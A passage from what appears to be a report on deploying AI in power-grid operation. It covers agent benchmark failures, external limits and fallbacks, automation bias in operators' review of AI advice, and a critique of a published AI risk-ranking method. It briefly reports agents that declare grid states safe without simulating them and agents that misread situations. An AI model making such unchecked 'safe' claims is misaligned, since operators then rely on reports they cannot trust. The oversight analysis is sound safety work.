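Models can also fail by misunderstanding the situation. *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (2026) gave models control of simulated household devices before, during and after a power cut. One model responded to a disaster warning by preparing to file a software bug report. Another kept applying a rule for the power cut after the power returned. A third treated the refrigerator as a non-critical load and switched it off. All of these were valid commands or reasonable-sounding plans, so a check of their format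 alone would have let them through.

A more dangerous error is to declare a grid safe without checking. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tests for this error. The agent has to find the most dangerous pairs of line failures among 1,035 possible pairs, but can simulate only 80 of them and list only 20. Each dangerous pair that the agent leaves off the list, or lists without simulating, counts as a "false-safe" error. Since there are 52 dangerous pairs and only 20 places, even a perfect agent would have a false-safe rate of 62%. The rate is therefore good for comparing agents, but it is not the chance that an agent would miss a real danger. The pilot also recorded simpler faults, such as malformed commands, repeated simulations and agents that never submitted an answer.

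Many of these agents work by trial and error. An agent in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) diagnoses a problem, carries out an action, recalculates the flows and checks whether every voltage is within 5% of its design value. It can repeat this up to 50 times. Failed attempts do no harm in a simulator, but on a real grid each one would be a switching action that might affect customers and other devices. Such an agent needs to experiment on a copy of the grid and send only the final answer to the equipment.

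### Limits outside the model

The best protection against a wrong output is to limit what it can do. In the solar farm, the plant controller could keep the network's command within 5 megavars of what the conventional voltage curve calls for. When the curve calls for absorbing 30 megavars, the worst possible command would then be to absorb 25, and the voltage would be 4.5% too high instead of 10%. Operators can work this out without understanding the network. However, the limit also means that the network can improve on the curve only slightly.

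Such a limit has to be part of the equipment or of software that the model can't change. For a language model, an instruction to stay within limits is only more text. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) states that "prompts are not enforceable constraints". Engineers also have to set the limit for the whole fleet. An error of 5 megavars at one farm is harmless, but the same error at 100 farms adds up to 500 megavars.

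When a task needs larger actions, software can simulate each one before it takes effect, but this check depends on an accurate model of the grid. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) measured this dependence on a 14-bus test grid. The program calculated the flows that each proposed action would cause and blocked any action that would overload a line, break a generator's limits, cut off too much demand or split the grid. With an exact model, it accepted no unsafe actions. When the real demand at each bus differed from the program's figures by up to 20%, it accepted 5.6% of the unsafe actions. When the real line ratings were 20% lower than in the program, it accepted 30%.

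Errors in demand partly cancelled out, but the line ratings were all wrong in the same direction. A utility can easily make that mistake by using winter ratings on a hot day, when lines can carry less. Rafy's program also used simplified equations that leave out voltage and reactive power, so it would have detected nothing unusual in Spain until plants began to disconnect. A program that approves one action at a time may also approve thirty that are safe separately but dangerous together, so it should calculate the combined effect of all the actions about to be taken.

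Rate limits can stop the inverters from overcorrecting. If each of the thirty inverters moves only 40% of the way towards its target on each pass, the first pass reduces the excess from 3% to 1.2%, and it stays there. Moving more than 80% of the way would make the swings grow again. Random delays between inverters also help, because the later ones can measure the effect of the earlier ones before acting. But a rate limit slows down helpful actions as well as harmful ones. In Spain, the grid needed a lot of reactive power absorbed within seconds, and a limit suited to calm conditions could have prevented that. Engineers can allow faster movement in the direction that brings the voltage back towards normal if they have checked the whole fleet for overcorrection.

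Protection relays should remain separate from the AI system, with their own sensors and no shared software. If a faulty meter gives the solar farm's network the wrong voltage, a relay on the same meter will get the wrong voltage too. Independence from the AI is not enough, though, because the relays in Spain were independent and protected their own plants but made the blackout worse. Utilities also have to check that relay settings suit the grid and that plants will stay connected through short disturbances. The expert panel recommends such checks, including after unexpected disconnections in normal operation.

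### A fallback that works under pressure

Every automated system needs a fallback for when it fails or operators stop trusting it. The simplest is to keep the last command, but this works poorly for voltage control. An inverter that keeps absorbing 30 megavars regardless of the voltage does not help when conditions change, and Spain's fixed power factor was little better. The conventional voltage curve is a much safer fallback because it still responds to the grid and needs no communication.

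Switching to a fallback can itself disturb the grid. If 50 solar farms rely on one AI service and each drops from absorbing 30 megavars to absorbing 20 when the service fails, the grid loses 500 megavars of absorption at once. The data centres caused a similar problem when they switched to backup power, which kept their computers running as their owners intended but suddenly removed 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. Farms should therefore switch gradually and at slightly different times.

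Operators also need to practise using their fallbacks. After the Iberian blackout, engineers tried to restart several regions of Spain from power stations that can start without outside electricity. Some attempts failed, and those regions had to wait for power from their neighbours. Telephone systems also failed at some distribution companies and power stations. People had rarely used these fallbacks. The panel now recommends realistic restart tests and joint training at least every three years.

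A utility could regularly test an AI controller by switching it off at a few solar farms for one day a month, on a different day at each, and comparing the results with a normal day. This would show whether the fallback still works, how much the AI contributes, and whether the utility has begun to run the grid so close to its limits that it can no longer do without the AI.

### The case for automation where people are too slow

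Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that the human role should depend on the task. They would allow fully automated AI for routine operation and for actions needed within milliseconds, such as stopping a cascade of failures, if the system works within preset limits and has a fallback. They would have a person supervise steady operation and approve each step when restoring supply after an outage. In a crisis, people would set the goals and limits.

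The argument that some grid actions must be automated because of their speed is hard to dispute. Spanish operators had shunt reactors available but not enough time to connect them. Requiring human approval for an action that must happen that quickly would in effect prevent it.

But Sharma and Pursiainen also argue that AI performs poorly during cascading failures, because these go beyond anything in the training data. Their proposal would therefore give AI the most freedom when they expect it to be least reliable. They rely heavily on the preset limits and the fallback to resolve this.

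Speed can be a reason to automate, but not necessarily with AI. A fixed rule can connect a shunt reactor whenever the voltage stays above 420 kilovolts for two seconds. It needs no training data, and an engineer can test it in an afternoon. The case for letting AI act directly is strong only where people are too slow and fixed rules are too crude. Choosing among 70,000 switching actions is too complex for a simple rule, but operators often have several minutes to respond to an overloaded line, so they can review the model's suggestion.

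Much of the remaining work can be divided between a model, human operators and the inverters. Once an hour, the model could choose each solar farm's voltage curve from a set that engineers have tested in combination. An operator could approve the choices for a whole region at a time, and the inverters would then follow the curves within milliseconds, with no AI in the fast control loop. This gives up some performance, since a curve chosen at noon may not be ideal at 12:30.

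Some tasks can't be divided this way. A company may want thousands of home batteries to share out a sudden shortage within seconds, based on how full each one is and what its owner will need that evening. It may have no good alternative to a model that acts by itself. The limits on each battery and on the fleet then have to be tight enough that the grid would survive the worst command the model could send.

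## What human review of AI recommendations catches and misses

An operator who has a few minutes can check a model's recommendation before it affects the grid. Suppose a model predicts that one line will overload if another fails, and recommends rerouting power through a substation. To review this properly, the operator has to notice the message, form an independent view of the problem, compare that view with the recommendation, decide, and complete the switching, all within a time limit.

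An operator's review of an AI recommendation can fail at several points. The recommendation may arrive among dozens of other messages. An operator who reads it before assessing the situation may accept it without forming a view, and one who has relied on the model for years may no longer know the grid well enough to form one. A thorough check may take longer than the time limit allows. In most of these cases the operator still clicks "approve", so a log of approvals is poor evidence that operators checked the recommendations.

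### One operator and a neural network in a replica control room

Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, tested a neural network that recommends how to prevent trouble if a line or transformer fails. They ran the test at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory with a realistic replica of a utility control room. The pilot had one participant, who solved seven problems on a 118-bus test grid, with and without the network's advice. The operations manual allowed 15 minutes to deal with a predicted voltage below 92% of the design value, and 30 minutes for one above 110%.

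The participant caught a serious weakness in the network's advice, which called for cutting off customers too often and left out common remedies such as starting idle power plants. The participant handled every problem without cutting anyone off.

Checking the advice took time, though. In four of the seven problems, the participant took between 19% and 96% longer with the advice than on the first attempt without it. The other three went faster, but the participant solved one of them from memory. These differences could be due to chance. Part of the delay came from the trivial design choice of identifying places by bus number. Operators know substations by name, so the participant had to translate.

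Good advice did little to build trust in the network. In one problem, a score for how heavily the participant intervened in the grid fell from 369 without the advice to 182 with it. The participant still took almost twice as long, made more checks and trusted the network less than the manual.

The participant also introduced an error in another problem. After using a practice console to find a solution that removed every violation, the participant left out one step on the console that represented the real grid, confident that it was unnecessary. The remaining violations were worse than those in the attempt without advice. Because the study had only one participant, it can illustrate how review goes right or wrong but not how often.

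Experts may also be able to tell when a model's output is unreliable. PNNL's *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024) describes an algorithm trained on data from the eastern US grid. Experts' ratings of their confidence in the algorithm predicted some of its behaviour that its built-in confidence score missed. The article does not give the number of experts or the size of the improvement.

### Eight operators at TenneT

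In Europe, most of the relevant work comes from AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project on AI for electricity, rail and air traffic control. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) studied GridOptions, which the Dutch grid operator TenneT uses to plan how to route power over the coming day. All eight senior operators who use the tool each completed 11 small tasks. Four operators needed no help, and the other four asked questions. The average trust score was 69 out of 100.

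Three of the eight operators then used the tool freely and rated its workload at 0 out of 100 and its usability at 92. The researchers had picked two of these three because they did especially well on the small tasks, so the other five might have rated it less favorably.

The larger limitation is that the test included no case in which the tool's advice was poor. It shows that operators can use GridOptions, but not whether they would catch a bad plan. A bad plan might get through because operators sometimes skipped the last step, a drawing of exactly which switches a plan would change, on the grounds that they already knew what it would show. Skipping it saves time with a familiar plan but would be dangerous with an unfamiliar one.

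The rest of the project has so far produced mostly preparatory work. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report in CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, covers the year to September 2025. It lists 62 indicators and 12 scenarios for evaluating AI systems, and protocols for measuring workload and trust, but reports no results from operators.

Rail could supply evidence sooner because dispatchers already work with such advice. Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB* reports that a German system gives dispatchers new recommendations every minute on several busy routes and leaves the final decision and the safety check to them. A record of which recommendations they reject, and which they later regret accepting, would be more informative than another questionnaire. *Governed negotiation for human-centric disruption-aware railway dispatching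 in flatland* (Ließner, Renold and colleagues, 2026) reports that dispatchers still resolve most conflicts by hand and under time pressure during major disruptions. The paper's own method for supporting dispatchers doesn't learn from data and has been pilot-tested in a simulator.

### False alarms and missing alarms

Operators can only review what they notice. A model that checks 500 possible faults every five minutes makes 48,000 checks in an eight-hour shift. If one case in 10,000 is dangerous, and the model flags all of those but also 1% of the harmless cases, the operator receives about 5 real alarms and 480 false ones, or roughly one alarm a minute. An operator who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right about 99% of the time.

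Cutting the false-alarm rate by 90% would still leave ten false alarms for every real one. Engineers can cut the rate further by making the model flag only the clearest cases, but then it starts to miss real dangers. Grouping repeated alarms about the same line helps more, because many of the 480 alarms will be the same mistake repeated five minutes later.

These alarms would reach operators who already have a lot to monitor. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), by researchers at the French grid operator RTE, describes operators watching dozens of screens and becoming overwhelmed by information, with few indications of what to do about it.

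An alarm system that stops giving alarms can be worse than one that gives too many. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, stopped working shortly after 2 pm. The software did not use AI. For more than an hour, the operators didn't realise it had failed. When a neighbouring utility phoned about a line that had tripped and reconnected, they had received no alarm and took no action. Three major lines then failed one after another, and by the end of the afternoon about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power.

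### Deference to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking. People act on the system's wrong advice, or fail to act because it gave no warning. The bias gets worse when the system is consistent. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers in a flight simulation supervised an automated engine monitor while doing two other tasks. They caught about a third of the monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability alternated between high and low.

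Experts can also show automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 80% | 20% |
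| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Most | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. It helped a lot when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong answer in more than half of those cases.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer whether or not it was right. So although post-hoc explanations give control-room reviewers something to check, a simulation of what the recommended action would do is more useful.

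### Skills that fade without use

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over the easy work and leaves people with the hardest cases and less practice for handling them. Marot, Rozier and colleagues apply this to grid operators. Learning an unfamiliar part of the grid can take an operator months of manual study. If persuasive recommendations replace that study, operators may lose their expertise gradually and discover the loss only when the system fails. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, similarly warned in 2024 that less human oversight can leave people with a weaker understanding of how AI outputs affect operations.

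The best measurement of the problem these warnings describe comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Before then, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of the examinations they performed without AI. The two periods involved different patients, and the doctors' workload may also have changed, so the AI may not account for the whole drop. Still, the rate fell among specialists within a few months of the change.

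### Too few minutes

In some emergencies, such as the Iberian blackout, the grid fails before anyone could review a model's recommendation. Even with a 15-minute limit, an operator who can solve a problem alone in 10 minutes, but needs 20 when also checking a model's advice, will run out of time.

Reviewing earlier gives operators more time but less certain information. For *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) spent two sessions in TenneT's control room while operators explained their reasoning aloud. A day ahead, operators have hours to think, but the wind forecast may be wrong. Close to real time, they can see the problem clearly but have to act at once. A plan that an operator carefully approved the evening before may therefore need another review in the morning, when operators have much less time.

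### When a reviewer lowers accuracy

Even a competent reviewer can make decisions worse, because people also reject good advice. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer catches and corrects, and f the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Then

error after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

Suppose a reviewer catches half of the wrong recommendations and changes 1% of the right ones to wrong ones. Review would then cut a model's error rate from 10% to 5.9%, but would raise an error rate of 1% to about 1.5%. It makes no difference overall when the model is wrong about 2% of the time.

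*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination outperformed both when people were better than AI, but when AI was better, adding people lowered its accuracy. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involve making a decision, as reviewing a recommendation does. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference.

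The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023. AI models have improved greatly since then, so a human reviewer probably now lowers accuracy on more tasks.

But missing a bad recommendation and spoiling a good one can do different amounts of harm. The model that is wrong 1% of the time makes 100 bad recommendations in 10,000. The reviewer stops 50 of these and spoils 99 good ones. If spoiling a good recommendation means running a more expensive power station for an hour, and a bad one can cause a blackout, review is well worth doing. The case for review is therefore strongest where rejecting advice is cheap and safe, and much weaker where doing nothing is dangerous, as when voltage is already rising.

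### How far the laboratory resembles a control room

Most of these experiments used people with little training in the task, who worked for about an hour with little at stake. Grid operators train for years, work in teams and can run a simulation before they act. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) found that air traffic controllers constantly judge how far they can trust their colleagues, institutions and tools. People with that habit should be harder to mislead than laboratory volunteers.

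Other differences suggest that operators would miss more errors than people in experiments do. Experiments contain many errors because researchers need enough of them to count. In a control room, a good model may give excellent advice for months before its first serious mistake, and the 1993 experiment suggests that this consistency makes people less watchful. Operators also work long shifts, and no experimenter has warned them that something may be wrong.

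Professional pilots are probably the closest comparison. In a simulator study by Mosier and colleagues (1998), pilots received a false engine fire message while their other instruments showed no fire. They shut the engine down anyway, and many later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that neither practice nor instructions to be careful reliably prevent it.

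The percentages from mammography or flight simulation don't transfer to the grid, but the direction of the effect very likely does. Operators will probably catch advice that looks wrong to anyone who knows the grid, such as a recommendation to cut off customers when a power station is available. They are much less likely to catch a plausible mistake, such as a mistaken "safe" label for a windy night that resembles many safe ones.

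### The argument over the final say

In a November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations, NERC argued on human-factors grounds that operators should have the final say on actions an AI system generates. One reason for such a rule is that operators have information the model lacks, such as that a crew is working near a line. Another is that people who stop making decisions lose the ability to take over. Marot, Rozier and colleagues add that running a grid requires coordination, accountability and explanations, which they think only people can reasonably provide at present.

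Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) provide some direct support for the claim about local knowledge. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, they showed operators grid configurations that an optimisation program might choose, and asked whether they would switch to each one and, if not, why. The researchers turned the answers into rules for the program. The operators evidently had good reasons for rejecting configurations that looked acceptable in theory, and once the program contains those reasons, it no longer depends on someone remembering them.

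Critics argue that giving people a formal right to the final say can do harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. That person protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, but not the company. Investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention when they supervise automation.

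In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight they require. Green argues that the policies create a false sense of security, make it easier to adopt flawed algorithms, and shift responsibility from the institutions that choose the algorithms to the staff who use them. Green would require an institution to show evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm.

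A defender of NERC's position can reply that Green studied government decisions about people, in areas such as criminal justice and welfare. Grid operators, unlike caseworkers, often have a simulator that shows within minutes what a decision would do. Removing the operator would also leave the model's errors in place and take away the chance that someone catches them.

These replies are good reasons to keep the operator's veto, but they don't answer Green's demand for evidence, and an eight-person study that included no bad advice can't provide it. A utility can give operators the final say and still plan as if they will approve most mistakes that look plausible, by keeping the limits and independent checks it would want if nobody reviewed the recommendations. It should also record how long the operator had to decide and what was on the screen, so that anyone investigating a failure can tell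 whether the operator was careless or whether nobody could have caught the mistake.

### Designs that give the reviewer something to do

GridOptions gives operators a choice of plans instead of a single recommendation. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version, which covers nine substations in a congested part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid. The software calculates the line flows for every relevant way of connecting these substations, both with all lines in service and after each possible single outage. It then assembles day-long plans. Some keep line loading as low as possible, and others allow higher loading to reduce switching. Finally, it groups similar plans and keeps 20 to 30 that differ from each other.

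The operator sees the plans in a table, next to a default in which the substations keep their normal connections. The table shows the highest line loading in each hour, and the operator can open the detailed results for any possible loss. These figures come from the simulator TenneT uses in its ordinary work, so the operator doesn't have to rely on the optimisation program's own calculations. Relatively simple plans often cut the loading of congested lines by 10% to 20%.

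A new set of plans every day was too much for operators, who have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can use it. The calculations were also slow. TenneT therefore started with a fixed shortlist, which it updates about once a month after going through new plans with the operators. Much of the review then happens without time pressure, and operators choose each day among plans they already know.

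Giving reviewers a choice of plans helps them avoid a bad plan, but it doesn't protect against bad data, because all the plans rely on the same forecast. If the forecast underestimates solar output, every row of the table will be wrong in the same direction. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues suggest also checking plans afterwards against real-time measurements.

GridOptions doesn't yet let operators enter their own plan and compare it with the others. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues propose adding this in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), along with an alert whenever the tool recommends something for the first time. An operator who has to enter a plan must first form an independent view, a step that automation bias tends to eliminate. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues found that designs of this kind, such as asking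 people to decide before they see the AI's answer, reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, and busy operators may well feel the same.

Koster and colleagues have sketched how operators could work with recommendation software when they have different amounts of time to decide. A day ahead, an operator could ask the software to test a plan made for one weather forecast against a different forecast. Minutes before an overload, the operator would only name the affected region and limit the calculation to, say, five minutes, and the software would search within those bounds. These are designs on paper, and operators have not yet tested them under pressure.

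Practicing without the AI is the most direct way for operators to keep their skills, and Marot, Rozier and colleagues recommend regular training and manual problem-solving. A utility could hide the AI's recommendations for one routine problem in ten and score the operators' solutions against the model's. If scores fell, the utility would learn that operators were losing skill before an emergency exposed it.

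Instructors could also use training simulators to measure how well operators review recommendations, by slipping wrong but plausible ones into ordinary sessions and counting how many the operators catch. If operators caught all of 30, the utility could conclude with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that they miss fewer than about one in ten errors of that kind. If they missed half, the utility could tighten the limits on what the model may recommend.

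## How the three factors are ranked and how they combine

A utility has a limited number of engineers to test models, approve updates and train reviewers, so it must decide which AI systems need the most attention. Regulators have the same problem on a larger scale. Switzerland has more than 600 electricity market participants, and Heymann and colleagues calculate that if each had five to ten AI systems, there would be 3,000 to 6,000 to compare. They propose ranking such systems using seven yes-or-no questions, three of which are about black-box models, dynamic updates and automation.

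A company can apply the method quickly and without specialist knowledge. But it adds up the answers, whereas a grid failure usually requires several things to go wrong in sequence. Adding the answers is most misleading for systems that have all three properties.

### Six systems and seven questions

Heymann and colleagues tried the method on six uses of AI in electricity transmission that they considered promising:

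1. Demand forecasting. ENTSO-E's tool uses linear regression and related methods to produce hourly demand figures for planning studies.
2. Scarcity analysis. A program searches the results of 700 simulated market scenarios for readable rules about when supply falls short of demand. People label the shortages and interpret the rules.
3. Security assessment. A model, possibly a deep neural network, carries out dynamic security assessment on live data.
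4. Connection requests. A language model helps a grid operator's staff answer requests to connect renewable plants, drawing on earlier requests and grid documents.
5. Savings estimates. A model run by the Swiss Federal Office of Energy uses about 10,000 smart-meter profiles to estimate how much electricity the country saved during its 2022–23 energy-saving campaign.
6. Autonomous switching. A model reroutes power through the transmission grid in five-minute steps without human intervention.

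The questions cover the three properties, the data a system uses, and how far a failure could reach. "Human-sensed" data come from people's reports or behaviour rather than from instruments.

| Question | 1. Demand forecasting | 2. Scarcity analysis | 3. Security assessment | 4. Connection requests | 5. Savings estimates | 6. Autonomous switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-sensed data | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
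| Real-time data | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Privacy-sensitive data | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Black-box model | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dynamic update | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Automation | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harm beyond the local area | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Heymann and colleagues relied on outside documentation and on assumptions about how people use the systems. They had to make the most assumptions about security assessment and autonomous switching, which they class as futuristic.

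### From answers to a ranking

The ranking method, PROMETHEE II, compares the systems in pairs. On each question, a system that answers "no" beats one that answers "yes", and equal answers are a draw. Each win counts for the weight of the question. The weights add up to 1, so with equal weights a win is worth 1/7. The result for each system is its net flow:

net flow = (weighted wins − weighted losses) ÷ number of other systems

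It runs from −1 to 1, and a higher figure means less risk. (In the article's own notation the formula divides by the number of questions minus one, but its figures correctly use the five other systems.)

Take autonomous switching and the black-box question. Two systems answer "no" and four answer "yes". Switching loses to two systems and draws with three, so it scores −2 ÷ 5, or −0.4. Each of the two that answer "no" wins four times and scores 0.8. If Y of the six systems answer "yes" to a question, a "no" scores Y ÷ 5 and a "yes" scores −(6 − Y) ÷ 5. The gap between them is always 6 ÷ 5, or 1.2, whatever Y is. Every "yes" therefore costs a system 1.2 times the weight of the question, and all the pairwise comparisons reduce to a count:

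net flow = 1.2 × (average weighted share of "yes" answers − the system's own weighted share)

*Note on the PROMETHEE net flow computation* (Mareschal, 2015) proves the general version of this. When a criterion shows only which option is better, not by how much, PROMETHEE II gives the same ranking as the Borda count, a voting method that awards points by rank. With only two possible answers, options are ranked by their weighted count of "yes" answers.

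With yes-or-no answers, the method lets a good answer on one question fully make up for a bad answer on another, although Heymann and colleagues chose it partly because they expected it to prevent this. Security assessment could cause wide harm but uses no private data, and the savings estimate is the reverse. These differences cancel exactly, so the two tools tie, even though a failure in security assessment could contribute to a blackout and a failure in the savings estimate would put a wrong number on a government website.

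An earlier ranking method, from a paper Heymann co-wrote, has a similar weakness. *A 3D indicator for guiding AI applications in the energy sector* (Quest, Cauz and colleagues, 2022) scores applications on maturity, risk and benefits, and gives maturity 80% of the weight in a "profit-seeking" version. It places a tool for detecting electricity fraud in the "unacceptable" risk category, which is reserved for uses that the proposed AI Act would ban. The formula still ranks this tool above smart charging of electric vehicles because the tool is closer to the market.

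The table below gives the net flows with equal weights and with the mean of six experts' weights. The second set can be calculated from the published weights.

| System | "Yes" answers | Net flow, equal weights | Net flow, experts' mean weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity analysis | 1 | 0.457 | 0.354 |
| Demand forecasting | 2 | 0.286 | 0.150 |
| Connection requests | 3 | 0.114 | 0.189 |
| Security assessment | 5 | −0.229 | −0.195 |
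| Savings estimates | 5 | −0.229 | −0.101 |
| Autonomous switching | 6 | −0.400 | −0.396 |

The article's figure of −0.2857 for demand forecasting has the wrong sign. It should be +0.2857, because the system's published scores on the seven questions add up to 2.0, and 2.0 ÷ 7 is 0.2857. Net flows must also sum to zero, since every win for one system is a loss for another, but the published figures sum to −0.57. With the wrong sign, demand forecasting, which uses a linear regression, would rank as the second-riskiest of the six systems.

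The article's text ranks scarcity analysis first, "followed by AI systems 4 and 1" (connection requests and demand forecasting). This order matches the experts' mean weights, but with equal weights, demand forecasting comes before connection requests.

Net flows also depend on which systems are compared. If a company ranked only its demand forecasting, scarcity analysis and connection tools, the connection tool's net flow would fall from 0.114 to −0.214, even though the tool itself was unchanged. Heymann and colleagues suggest that regulators could derive thresholds from the scores. A threshold on the weighted count of "yes" answers would be safer, because a system's count doesn't depend on the other systems in the comparison.

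### What six experts thought mattered most

The experts set their weights with the revised Simos procedure. Each expert ranked seven cards, one per question, by importance, stacking any that were equal. The expert could add blank cards to widen the gap between two ranks, and finally stated how many times more important the top card was than the bottom one.

One expert with more than five years in public administration ranked black box and dynamic update lowest, followed by human-sensed and private data, then real-time data and automation, with wide harm at the top. The expert placed one blank card in each gap and called wide harm ten times as important as the bottom pair. The four levels are therefore evenly spaced, at 1, 4, 7 and 10 points. The seven cards add up to 34 points, so black box gets a weight of 1 ÷ 34, or 0.029, and wide harm gets 10 ÷ 34, or 0.294.

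| Question | Mean weight | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm beyond the local area | 0.246 | 0.180 | 0.294 |
| Automation | 0.170 | 0.099 | 0.240 |
| Privacy-sensitive data | 0.167 | 0.080 | 0.230 |
| Human-sensed data | 0.129 | 0.023 | 0.230 |
| Real-time data | 0.107 | 0.026 | 0.206 |
| Dynamic update | 0.093 | 0.026 | 0.233 |
| Black-box model | 0.087 | 0.029 | 0.127 |

Equal weights would be 0.143 each. The experts gave wide harm much more than that, and black-box models and dynamic updates much less. (The printed card orders contain slips. Two list wide harm twice and omit another question, and a third has one blank card too many for the published weights. None of this changes a mean weight by more than 0.003.)

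Six people are too few to settle how much each property matters, and they disagreed widely. One ranked dynamic updates joint first, while three ranked them last or joint last. Four of the six had about three years of experience or less in the energy industry or energy policy, and the article doesn't describe any of them as a control-room operator.

The question itself may also be flawed, because experts have to give each property a single weight that covers very different uses. An expert thinking of a demand forecast can reasonably rate opacity as minor, because staff soon see whether the forecast was right. The same expert might rank opacity near the top for a model that switches transmission lines.

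The weights also mix different kinds of harm. Heymann and colleagues say they focus on risks to the functioning of the power system. Yet private data received almost twice the weight of a black-box model, although a leak of smart-meter readings doesn't make a blackout more likely. Both harms deserve attention, but a utility can't tell from a single score whether the risk is to privacy or to the power system.

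### Why autonomous switching always comes last

Heymann and colleagues tested the ranking with a Monte Carlo simulation, which drew many random sets of weights. Each weight lay between the lowest and highest value in the experts' or equal-weight sets. Autonomous switching came last in every run, and scarcity analysis came first in almost every run. Connection requests and demand forecasting often swapped second and third place. Savings estimates were usually fourth and security assessment fifth.

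The answers guaranteed the result for autonomous switching, so it is not strong evidence. Switching has every "yes" given to demand forecasting, scarcity analysis, security assessment and savings estimates, plus at least one more, so it ranks below them under any positive weights. Only the connection tool has a "yes" that switching lacks, for human-sensed data. The tool would rank below switching only if that question had more weight than real-time data, dynamic update, automation and wide harm combined, which the permitted ranges rule out.

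The comparison between autonomous switching and security assessment is stranger, because their answers differ only on privacy. Heymann and colleagues say autonomous switching ranks last because it affects critical operations directly and almost immediately, but security assessment has the same answers on automation, real-time data and wide harm. Controlling the grid's switching scores as riskier than assessing the grid's stability only because the switching system uses private data.

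Scarcity analysis's first place is less secure than the simulation suggests. With the weights of two of the six experts, the connection tool ranks ahead of it. These experts gave little weight to human-sensed and private data and a lot to widespread harm. The simulation drew each weight separately, so it rarely reproduced that combination.

More importantly, the simulation varied only the weights and kept all 42 answers fixed, even though several of them are doubtful. With equal weights, changing one answer moves a system's score by 0.17 relative to every other system, as much as the gap between first and second place.

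### Answers that don't follow the annex

The table counts demand forecasting and savings estimates as automated, although neither meets the annex's rule. If demand forecasting were counted as not automated, it would tie with scarcity analysis for first place.

The savings estimate changes even more. The article marks it as a black box, but *Real-time estimates of Swiss electricity savings using streamed smart meter data* (2025) describes a generalised additive model, which is a readable alternative. The researchers chose this model to measure each contribution precisely, and estimated that consumption fell by about 4.8% in the winter of 2022–23. The Swiss Data Science Center's *SFOE Energy Dashboard* confirms the type of model and lists Heymann among the project's partners, so the table's answer is probably a mistake.

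The annex also counts data as real-time only if the results are used for operational actions. The savings estimate feeds an information dashboard, so its answer on real-time data should be "no". Two "yes" answers remain, for private data and dynamic updates, though neither description of the project mentions automatic retraining. These corrections alone move the savings estimate from a tie with security assessment to third place, ahead of the connection tool.

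The answers for autonomous switching are also questionable. Heymann and colleagues cite *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2019) as their source for the task. The paper describes the first of RTE's competitions. Competitors trained their agents before submitting them for tests on a simulated grid with 14 substations. The agents received the total demand at each point on the grid, not household readings. Transmission operators also normally use demand totals for many customers, which the annex doesn't count as private. Without the privacy answer, autonomous switching ties with security assessment. If engineers also froze the agent after training, as they could, switching would rank as less risky.

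The method has left out something important, because few engineers would accept that an autonomous switching agent is safer than a tool that labels grid states. In practice, companies would probably supply the answers themselves. Heymann and colleagues acknowledge that companies may under-report to avoid regulatory costs, or may not know about every AI system in use, and suggest outside audits and standard documentation.

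### Multiplying along the chain

A simple formula follows the path from a fault in a model to a harmful action:

harmful actions per year = F × (1 − D) × (1 − R)

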